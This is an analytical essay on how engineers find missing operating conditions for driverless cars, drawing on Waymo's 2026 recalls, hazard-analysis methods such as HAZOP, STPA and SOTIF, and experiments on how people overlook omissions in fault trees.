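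A crash at a junction, which TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates to 8 May 2026, also involved two conditions that the car could handle separately. A police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the road ahead cleared, the car moved off without a signal and collided with another vehicle. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports Waymo's explanation that the software did not reliably retain an officer's command while something blocked the view.

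The officer's case also shows a weakness in describing situations only by their current attributes. A junction where an officer signalled "stop" five seconds ago, and is now out of sight, can look identical to a junction with no officer, but the safe action differs. The description therefore needs an attribute for what happened earlier. Waymo's software had this information but failed to keep it, as Uber's software failed to keep Herzberg's earlier positions.

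### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The designers must have considered water, because the car detected it and slowed. Of the four gaps, this failure is closest to a limit in the wrong place, because the car only slowed at a depth where it should have stopped on this road. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have had no instruction to stop for water on faster roads.

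As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars may drive. A car cannot detect a flood before reaching it, so Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A month later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to Waymo cars driving into flooded areas, which suggests that the narrower conditions had not kept the cars away from floods.

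### Construction zones, before and after the fix

Construction zones caused Waymo more trouble than any other condition in 2026. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later reports by Tiền Phong and by Infobae in *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway works | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
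| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active works | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operating conditions to reduce exposure to closures |
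| 9 November | Three more cars entered works marked by cones | Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November; California banned its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November |

Waymo said that in the May events its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger, recalled seeing signs, lights and police in the distance as his car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it suggests that the warnings were visible from inside the car.

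CBS News reported that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the ban, said the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The DMV said three cars entered roadworks on Route 101 on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, while Waymo reported an entry by three cars on 9 November. These may be two incidents or two dates for the same one.

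Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy on 30 November. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November.

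### Were Waymo's failures unforeseen?

One possible explanation for all of these failures is that the world has too many surprises. Hogan takes roughly this view in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. He thinks robotaxis cope well with normal roads but struggle when something unexpected happens, because driving depends on social understanding as well as rules.

Hogan's main example is an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars that were carrying out a "traffic break". In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan himself was confused when he first saw one.

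The traffic break is probably the Waymo freeway incident that could most fairly be called a surprise. Khastgir's taxonomy has an entry for special vehicles but no value for a police car whose movements amount to an order to stay behind. Still, by Hogan's own account, anyone who drives on Californian freeways for long enough will meet a traffic break, so Waymo's analysts could have learned of it by asking a patrol officer.

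Unforeseen conditions do not explain the other failures well. Waymo had written rules for school buses, its cars detected the flood, and the car at the junction obeyed the officer's first signal. Construction zones are well known too, and both Khastgir's taxonomy and Mercedes-Benz's conditions for its motorway system account for them.

Some of the eight events between 1 October and 6 November may still have involved unforeseen conditions, because "construction zone" is a very broad label. Crews close lanes with cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, and each layout may include something new to the software that the list doesn't mention. Waymo itself attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times.

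An unlisted condition is a less convincing explanation for the failures around cones. Waymo's cars drove between cones in May, the company installed software meant to improve recognition of construction zones, and cars entered coned-off works again in November. In SOTIF terms, the scenario had been known and hazardous since May at the latest. A longer list would not have helped, because the scenario was already on it and the remedy did not work well enough.

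Restricting the operating domain also proved difficult. On 6 November, Waymo tried to reduce its cars' exposure to closures, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. A company has to know where closures are to exclude them reliably, and crews can move them at short notice. Waymo eventually excluded freeways altogether, a restriction it could enforce with just a map.

### Waymo's crash rates

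Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane events and attributed only one collision to the fault with hand signals. It found the first known school-bus event through its own monitoring.

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. It also claims to be 13 times safer for crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but independent evidence points in a similar direction. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road.

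If the comparisons are fair, most people are safer in a Waymo than with an average human driver. The cars could still perform poorly in a rare condition, as in the carnival costume example. At half a million trips a week, Waymo made nearly 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, so 11 closed-lane events amount to about four per million trips. For a road worker, the relevant rate is the share of closed lanes that the cars entered. That would be about 0.01% if they met 100,000 closures, but about 1% if they met only 1,000.

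In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested this kind of figure for school buses, asking how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain at the time of each incident. A fair comparison also needs the rate at which human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo's Safety Board considered that rate before it decided on that recall, and humans may do so more often.

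The absence of collisions in closed lanes is encouraging, but there were only 11 entries. If each had carried the same independent risk of a collision, a risk as high as 24% would still have produced no collisions about one time in twenty.

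## How do engineers search systematically for conditions to list?

A patrol officer could have told Waymo's analysts about traffic breaks, and roadside signs in Tempe suggested that pedestrians crossed there. To find such conditions before an accident, engineers need a procedure that leads them to ask the right questions. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that descriptions of operating domains depend on people's understanding of how the surroundings vary and where the system's limits lie. Search methods extend that understanding by taking analysts through a set of prompts, but the resulting list is at best complete relative to those prompts.

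Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example for comparing the methods. Its sensors scan for obstacles ahead, its software estimates whether the car will hit them, and the system brakes if the driver does not.

### Checklists

The easiest way to find missing conditions is to consult a list that somebody else has already written. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) provides one for people who validate self-driving cars. It covers the operating domain, the objects and events a car must respond to, its manoeuvres and its handling of faults. The objects include funeral processions, draft animals, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft. The events include attempted carjackings, civilians directing traffic and pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber's designers had not considered mid-block crossings, but the list could not have helped them prevent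 the crash in Tempe because it appeared ten months later.

An analyst working on emergency braking asks how the system would respond to each entry. For wind-blown objects, the car might brake hard for a plastic bag while a lorry is following closely. For cargo spills, the sensors might miss a plank because it lies so flat on the road.

Koopman and Fratrik write that "any such list is unlikely to be complete". They say they aim only to keep validation from missing issues that people already know about. A checklist is therefore complete only relative to its compilers' experience. Engineers can add to it after every accident and reuse it with little effort, but it gives them no procedure for finding conditions its compilers did not know about.

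### Guidewords applied to the design

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, analysts generate prompts by taking one design parameter at a time, such as braking force, and combining it with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late". For each combination that makes sense, they look for possible causes and consequences. A team of five or six analysts usually carries out the study, according to Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*.

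Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply three of these words to braking for a stationary vehicle. "No" means the car fails to brake and "less" means it brakes too weakly, and either way it may hit the vehicle ahead. "More" means the car brakes too hard, so the vehicle behind may hit it.

The team can check every pair of parameter and guideword, so the study can be complete relative to the design description and the list of guidewords. Operating conditions come in only when the analysts discuss causes. The guidewords reliably lead them to ask why the car might not brake, but whether anyone answers "thick fog" or "a carnival costume" depends on what the analysts know.

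### Unsafe commands

In *STPA Primer*, Leveson (2013) writes that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has the same goal as older hazard analysis methods but a different theory of accidents. The older methods grew out of reliability theory and concentrate on parts that fail. STPA treats a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as intended.

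Analysts first decide which accidents they want to prevent and draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. In the braking system that Sulaman and colleagues analysed, a radar and a camera report objects to a collision controller, which estimates the probability of a crash and warns the driver. If the driver does not react, the collision controller signals the brake controller. Another controller reduces engine torque.

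Next, the analysts take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table gives the results for the signal that sets the braking pressure.

| Type of unsafe control action | Result for the brake signal | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | Collision | Catastrophic |
| The controller gives an unsafe or incorrect command | Collision | Catastrophic |
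| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Too late: collision. Too early: needless braking | Catastrophic; moderate |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Stopping too soon marked "not applicable" | None given |

Finally, engineers work out what could cause each unsafe command. The analysis of 14 commands and signals revealed 22 hazards, with causes such as broken sensors, late messages and an incomplete process model, which is a controller's internal representation of what it controls.

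The last row is odd, because a car that releases its brakes halfway can still hit the obstacle. Perhaps the analyst thought of the signal as a single message that cannot stop early. The method made the analyst consider the case but could not guarantee a good answer.

An STPA is complete only relative to the control structure that the analysts draw. If Waymo's analysts had included remote staff as a controller whose command is "proceed through the dark junction", the third type of unsafe action would have prompted them to ask what happens if that command comes too late. When they looked for causes of the delay, they could have found a city-wide power cut. If they had drawn only one car and its sensors, they would have had no reason to ask.

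None of the causes in the STPA of the braking system is a road or weather condition. The method allows such causes, but its prompts are about commands. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) suggests looking for hazards in the surroundings first, then using STPA to study the unsafe commands they might cause.

### From a weakness to its trigger

In a SOTIF analysis, engineers look for conditions that activate a weakness in the sensors, the algorithms or the vehicle's response. ISO 21448 suggests examining the system's architecture for such weaknesses, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that it offers no concrete method. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues developed a procedure and tried it on SPIDER, a robot vehicle that detects obstacles with four lidars and brakes for them.

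The engineers began with a simple operating domain, a dry one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They identified two hazards: the robot might not stop in time, or it might brake for an object that isn't there. They then split the braking function into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation.

They compiled a database of possible triggers from the ISO standard's annex and the BSI taxonomy. They added conditions to the domain one at a time and discussed which part of the function each would affect.

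| Added condition | Part affected | Effect | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, visibility below 500 m | Sensing | The lidars see less far | Collision |
| Heavy fog, visibility below 200 m | Sensing | Fog particles look like objects | Needless braking |
| Rain above 7.6 mm/h | Actuation | The wet road lengthens the stopping distance | Collision |

The rain example can be worked out in numbers. The robot brakes when the distance to the object falls to

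d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b,

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the highest acceleration it might reach during that time, and b its assumed braking deceleration. With their values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², d is 40.1 metres. At a steady 50 km/h, the robot covers 13.9 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 26.2. Suppose that rain cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s². The robot then needs 32.2 metres and hits the object at about 21 km/h, although its lidars detected the object perfectly.

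Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose deciding which conditions deserve this attention by considering whether a condition changes what the sensors receive and whether it changes the harm a mistake would cause. An obstacle's colour can affect the camera image without making a collision worse. Road friction can change the harm without changing what the sensors receive, and the presence of an obstacle affects both. Analysts can ignore a feature that affects neither.

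They reserve the term "triggering condition" for conditions that affect the system's input, so a slippery road would not be one for a camera-based system. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues do count it as one. This difference in wording is harmless as long as a team that divides its work by these categories agrees on who examines friction.

This kind of analysis is only as complete as the architecture description and the database of conditions. A condition missing from both taxonomies will also be missing from the database. The procedure also covers few combinations, because Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added conditions one at a time in what they call a first iteration.

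Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, from a weakness in the system to the conditions that expose it, and this can produce an attribute that no taxonomy contains. An engineer who knows that lidar depends on reflected light can ask which objects reflect little of it, and arrive at black paint or glass. This method requires knowing the weakness first, which is feasible for lidar, whose physics is well understood, but much harder for a neural network that misses people in costume for reasons nobody can explain.

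Assumptions about a component's inputs narrow the analysis further. Conrad and Schildbach analysed their trajectory planner on the assumption that it receives a complete list of moving objects every 50 milliseconds and that its map data are always accurate. This division of labour is sensible for a component that several vehicles might use, but it leaves another team to find anything that makes the detector overlook a person.

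### Guidewords applied to the road

Czarnecki also uses guidewords, but he applies them to the surroundings instead of the design, and his set is broader than HAZOP's, to suit the variety of road conditions. His method, GOBI, starts from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things on and around a road and the relations between them. The ontology includes road users, infrastructure, stray objects, weather, buildings and social events such as festivals and protests. He regards the ISO, BSI and ASAM vocabularies as a useful start, but the method typically needs far more detail than they provide.

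In the top-down pass, the analyst combines elements of the ontology with dozens of guidewords, such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning", "illegal" and "exploding", and discards combinations that make no sense. For example, "exploding" and "manhole" give an exploding manhole, a real hazard in New York, where the fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018.

The analyst then studies causes, warning signs and suitable responses. Smouldering cables or leaking methane can fill a manhole with flammable gas, and smoke may escape from the cover's vents for minutes before the gas explodes. The right response is to keep well away from the manhole, but an emergency braking system that detects only obstacles would not do this.

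The bottom-up pass uses public recordings, mainly from dashcams. Czarnecki searches for examples of each condition, checks that they are authentic and records what they contain. A recording often shows something he wasn't looking for, which he adds to the catalogue. Sometimes he also adds a new element to the ontology or a new guideword as a result. In one video from a motorway in Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts and the truck veers into oncoming traffic. He assigns 11 hazardous conditions to less than four seconds of the video, including flying debris, a cloud of dust and another driver's evasive manoeuvre.

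The catalogue has 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. About 100 of the conditions came from the initial top-down pass, in which the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped propose candidates. The other 247 or so, about 71%, came from the recordings.

#### What the ratio can support

In the first pass, an experienced researcher with a detailed ontology, a long list of guidewords and two language models produced fewer than a third of the conditions that ended up in his catalogue. Recordings can also supply an attribute that is missing altogether, because a camera records whatever is in front of it, whether or not anybody has a word for it.

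The ratio is a poor way to compare the two approaches, though. The first pass was only the start of the project, while the second involved well over a thousand recordings. Czarnecki also kept extending the ontology and the guidewords, so a second top-down pass with the enlarged lists would probably produce many more than 100 conditions.

The count also depends on how finely he divides the conditions. For example, the catalogue has many subclasses of foreign objects on the road. If he listed "object on the road" in the first pass and then used the recordings to split it into ladders, mattresses and tyres, he would count three new conditions in the second pass even though the first had already covered them.

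The ratio also doesn't show how much is still missing. Czarnecki writes that the catalogue "remains incomplete", and the 347 hazards could be most of those on North American roads or a small part of them. A fairer test would keep the vocabulary fixed, give both approaches the same number of working hours, and check the two lists against incidents that neither approach had used.

#### What people film

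Dashcams are common enough to capture a great deal. Czarnecki cites estimates that about 30% of vehicles in the United States and 11% in Canada have one. Owners tend to share unusual footage, which helps engineers find unusual conditions but makes the number of recordings a bad guide to how often each condition occurs. Footage of people riding on the outside of moving cars is easy to find online, while footage of an earthquake felt on a bridge is not.

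Most of the conditions in the catalogue come from scenes with human drivers. People have no reason to upload a video of a condition that looks ordinary to them, even if it would confuse a detector. A pedestrian in a bulky costume might appear in the catalogue because the costume is amusing, but an overloaded phone network would not be visible in a video.

### Searching in simulation

Engineers can also have a computer search for failures. They describe a scenario with parameters such as the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and the road's friction, and run the braking software in a simulator. After each run they calculate how close the car came to a crash. One measure is the time to collision, which for a stationary obstacle is the remaining distance divided by the car's speed. An optimisation program then changes the parameters to make this number as small as possible.

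This works well for finding unexamined combinations and misplaced limits, because a program can try thousands of settings that no analyst would bother to discuss. But it cannot try every combination. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion, which would take about 317 years at one second per run.

Engineers therefore have to choose what to simulate. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) propose combining six layers of an operating domain, from road geometry to digital information, with 21 behaviours, such as emergency braking. Each combination gives a family of scenarios to test. They say the taxonomy is incomplete and cite earlier research that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run.

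This kind of search can vary only what the simulator represents. If simulated rain blurs the sensor data but does not change the friction, the robot from the rain example will stop in time on every run. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues consider realistic sensor models the main difficulty, because they are complex to build and need a lot of computing power.

Learned generative simulators partly loosen this limit. A programmer has to build every object in a conventional simulator, whereas a generative simulator is a neural network that learns from recordings to produce new scenes. It can show a flooded street or a person in costume without anyone having defined an attribute for floods or costumes. A random sample of its scenes could therefore, in principle, contain a condition nobody has listed.

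Whether a simulator trained on recorded clips reveals unlisted conditions depends on how engineers use it. If costumes appear in one training clip in 10,000, a simulator that faithfully reproduces its training data will show them about as rarely. Engineers can ask for more costumes, but only if they have already thought of them. The simulated sensor data are also likely to be least accurate for things that are rare in the training data, so a failure in a strange scene may come from the simulator rather than the braking software. Conditions outside the scene, such as a queue of requests to remote staff, are missing unless somebody adds them.

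### Do the methods find different hazards?

Caseley, Guerra and Froom (2006) note that some techniques appear to work better in some industries than in others. Few controlled studies have compared them. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with two older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA). In FMEA, analysts ask how each component could fail and with what effect. In FTA, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

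Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, and merged its members' findings into one list of software safety requirements.

| Mean result | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" of requirements | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
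| Coverage of types of requirement | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA seems to be the most thorough of the three. However, they define recall as a method's share of all the requirements that the three methods produced, and the three mean recalls add up to exactly 1. This suggests that they counted each group's findings separately, even where two groups had found the same thing. If so, recall reflects only how long each method's list was, and we can't use it to tell whether STPA found anything the others missed. STPA also took longer, and its lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10% when recall is measured per minute.

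Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, and counted the types each method found. STPA found 70% of the types that the three methods found together, so the other 30% came from FMEA and FTA. These numbers are rough because the study had only nine group sessions and inexperienced analysts, but they don't support relying on one method alone.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on the emergency braking system described above. One analyst had applied STPA in an earlier study, and another, who had not read its results, applied FMEA. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, of which 30 were distinct. Sulaman and colleagues report that both methods found 13 of these, only STPA found nine and only FMEA found eight. But their own mapping shows 11 that only STPA found, because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA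 hazards.

By either count, each method yielded at least eight hazards that the other missed. Only the STPA analyst listed needless braking caused by a false signal, while only the FMEA analyst listed a failed switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker who imitates a sensor. Neither analyst found a hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it first warns the driver, who could react badly.

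Each method had one analyst, so the difference may come from the people as much as from the procedures. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially those involving software and human factors. Leveson invented STPA, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

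The evidence favours using more than one method, at least for hazards inside the system. It is less certain that this holds for operating conditions, because the two comparisons counted software requirements and faulty signals, not features of the road. They could also test the methods only against one another, so hazards that every analyst missed went uncounted. An experimenter could measure such omissions by giving analysts the design of a system whose later accidents are on record but unknown to them, then counting how many of the causes they listed.

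## Why do analysts overlook the gaps in their own lists?

Analysts stop searching for operating conditions when they decide the list is long enough. That decision depends on how much they think is still missing, and psychologists have found that people judge this badly once they have a list in front of them.

### Why the car won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked college students why a car might fail to start. The students worked from a fault tree with six main branches, including the battery and the fuel system, that were divided into detailed causes such as loose terminals. A seventh branch covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

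Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. A broken starter motor keeps a car from starting whether or not the diagram lists it, so these two groups should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table gives the average answers, as reported later by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) in *Facts vs. Fears*.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26) |
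|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The full-tree group gave the starting, ignition and mischief branches a combined 39 percentage points. When those branches were missing, "all other problems" should have gained all 39 points, but it gained only 6.2, or 16% of the correct amount. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing instead, it gained 14.9 of the 53.3 points it should have, or 28%. The students gave the rest to the branches they could still see.

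The instructions had told every group that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a general warning was not enough to correct the error. A second study gave the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures less likely overall. This second effect is more worrying for a safety analysis, because leaving out causes made the car seem more reliable.

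The "correct" shares in the table come from other students' guesses, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that the answers depended on how the tree was drawn, but not which tree gave more accurate answers.

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", but the correct share was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people.

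That conclusion seems too harsh. The mechanics moved 15.5 of the 38.1 points they should have moved, or 41%, compared with the students' 16% on the same tree. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased. Expertise appears to reduce the problem, though the mechanics still adjusted too little.

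### Probability attached to descriptions

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

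P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

"Unpacking" a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The ordinary rules of probability require the whole to be exactly as probable as its parts taken together. Here the parts can receive more support than the whole, because naming them brings to mind evidence that the general phrase does not.

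The car experiment shows how large the gap can be. If each percentage point in the full-tree column counts as one unit of support, the battery, fuel and engine branches have 53.3 units and everything else has 46.8. When the students saw only those three branches, they gave "all other problems" 14%. If the three branches kept their support, the support s for "all other problems" must satisfy s / (s + 53.3) = 0.14, which gives about 8.7 units. The same phrase had 7.8 units on the full tree, where it covered far fewer causes. Its support therefore rose by less than one unit when it also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief.

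The same assumption predicts shares of 43% for the battery, 31% for fuel and 12% for the engine, which match the students' answers to the nearest percentage point. It is less accurate for the tree without a battery branch, where it predicts 39% for the starting system, 29% for ignition and 10% for mischief, while the students gave 36%, 34% and 7%.

Wisniewski and colleagues found that unpacking a description did not generally raise its judged probability, and that naming unrepresentative examples lowered it. Reviewers asked about "low-flying aircraft, draft animals or any other object" might therefore think other objects less likely than reviewers asked only about "any other object". Examples are more likely to help if they are typical of what is missing, but such examples are hard to choose when nobody knows what is missing.

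Khastgir's taxonomy has no group for everything else, so a reviewer who works through it is prompted even less than the students were to consider how much might lie outside the listed groups.

### Forgetting, filing or trusting

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three of the possible reasons why the students gave "all other problems" so little weight. The missing causes may not have come to mind, which psychologists call an availability effect. The categories may have been ambiguous, so that a student who saw no ignition branch counted a worn spark plug as an engine problem. Or the students may have trusted the tree's author to include every important cause, which would be a question of credibility.

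Russo and Kolzow varied the story that came with the fault tree to make it more or less credible. In separate tasks, they recorded which causes people thought of and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was the general problem, and ambiguity added to it when the tree's designer could not make the causes or categories unambiguous. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although people had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible.

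If misplaced trust were the reason reviewers overlook gaps, a manager could tell them that a list was only a draft and expect them to allow for omissions. If the missing items don't come to mind, reviewers need something to prompt them, such as reading incident reports or writing their own list before they see the existing one. Writing their own list first makes sense whether a colleague or a language model drafted the existing one.

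Availability can also lead people to set a limit in the wrong place. Slovic and colleagues quote research by Kates on people who lived on flood plains. These people seemed to think that losses larger than those from recent floods weren't worth worrying about. An engineer who chooses a rainfall limit from the worst storm in the test records could make the same mistake.

Another possible explanation, from Fox and Clemen (2005) in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, is that people start by giving every listed category equal probability and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it.

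Starting from equal shares can explain only part of the car result. With seven categories, the four that the researchers later merged would start with a combined 4/7, or 57%. With four categories, "all other problems" would start with 25%. People who never adjusted these starting values would therefore show a drop of 32 points, and any adjustment towards a fixed belief would make the drop smaller. The students' answers were far from equal shares, yet their estimates fell by 33 points on one pruned tree and 38 on the other. Availability is the obvious candidate for the rest of the effect.

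The wider finding that people's answers depend on how the possibilities are divided has held up, with qualifications. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a related 2003 experiment as a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the results were known. It supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected. It did not repeat the fault-tree experiment.

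### Can an expert certify that nothing is missing?

Companies often ask an experienced engineer to confirm that a safety analysis has no dangerous omissions. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) examines what such an opinion could rest on. Experts are fairly good at finding mistakes in a design because they recognise cues that point to a flaw. They can see a wrong symbol in a fault tree, but nothing on the page shows that a cause is missing, so they have to compare the tree with their memory of complete and incomplete trees for similar systems.

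According to Strigini, to acquire this kind of judgement an engineer must have seen many similar problems, learned the correct answers afterwards and had evidence that was relevant to those answers. Someone who reviews operating domains would find these requirements hard to meet. An analyst can learn of a misspelled value the same day but may hear nothing for years about an omitted attribute, and would also hear nothing if the list were complete. Few people can have followed many driverless fleets for long enough to learn which lists were missing something.

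Strigini also argues that when the required reliability is very high, it is more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts failure than one who predicts success, because the expert is more likely to have seen failures of that kind. Lists are similar in that an engineer can prove one incomplete by naming a missing condition but has no comparable way to prove one complete. Strigini acknowledges that his choice of sources favours a pessimistic view of human judgement, and he treats the experiments as a reason to check experts, not to dismiss them.

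### Old analyses and later accidents

Another way to test analysts is to compare their work with what happened afterwards. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked a way that a disaster could happen. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart.

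These cases show that competent engineers can miss something important, but not how often they do, because Slovic and colleagues chose the cases for their failures. To measure the share missed, a researcher would have to choose old analyses without knowing how the systems had fared, collect all the later accidents and count how many had causes the analyses did not list. Even then, the result would leave out hazards that had not yet caused an accident.

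Researchers have measured how well experts make a related judgement, which is how far off their own estimates could be. In a 1976 study described by Slovic and colleagues, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. Three or four of the seven ranges should have contained it, but none did.

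One embankment is a small test, and the seven answers may not be independent. If the engineers had learned the same methods, one weakness in those methods could have misled them all. The same problem arises when a company hires several teams to check one another's lists.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Capture-recapture is a method for counting animals, but analysts can also apply it to hazards. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the biologist concludes that the first catch contained about half the fish in the lake.

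Suppose that team A finds 60 hazards in a system and team B, working separately, finds 50, of which 30 are also on team A's list. Team B has found 30 of team A's 60 hazards, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 50 must be half of the total, so the total is 100. In general, the estimate is

N = (A's hazards × B's hazards) / hazards in common = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different hazards, so an estimated 20 remain unfound.

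Before the calculation, somebody must decide which of the teams' hazards are the same. If a stricter judge accepts only 25 matches, the estimated total rises to 120. The teams have then found 85 different hazards, which leaves 35 unfound instead of 20.

In Sulaman and colleagues' comparison of STPA and FMEA, STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with a reported overlap of 13. The estimated total is 22 × 21 / 13, or about 35.5, which would leave five or six hazards beyond the 30 that the analysts found. If we count each pair of narrow FMEA hazards that matches one broad STPA hazard as a single hazard, the FMEA total falls to 19 and the overlap to 11. The estimate then rises to 38, which would leave eight hazards unfound.

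#### Why shared training makes the estimate too low

The formula assumes that team B is no more likely to find a hazard team A found than one team A missed. This assumption usually fails when the teams have the same training and checklist.

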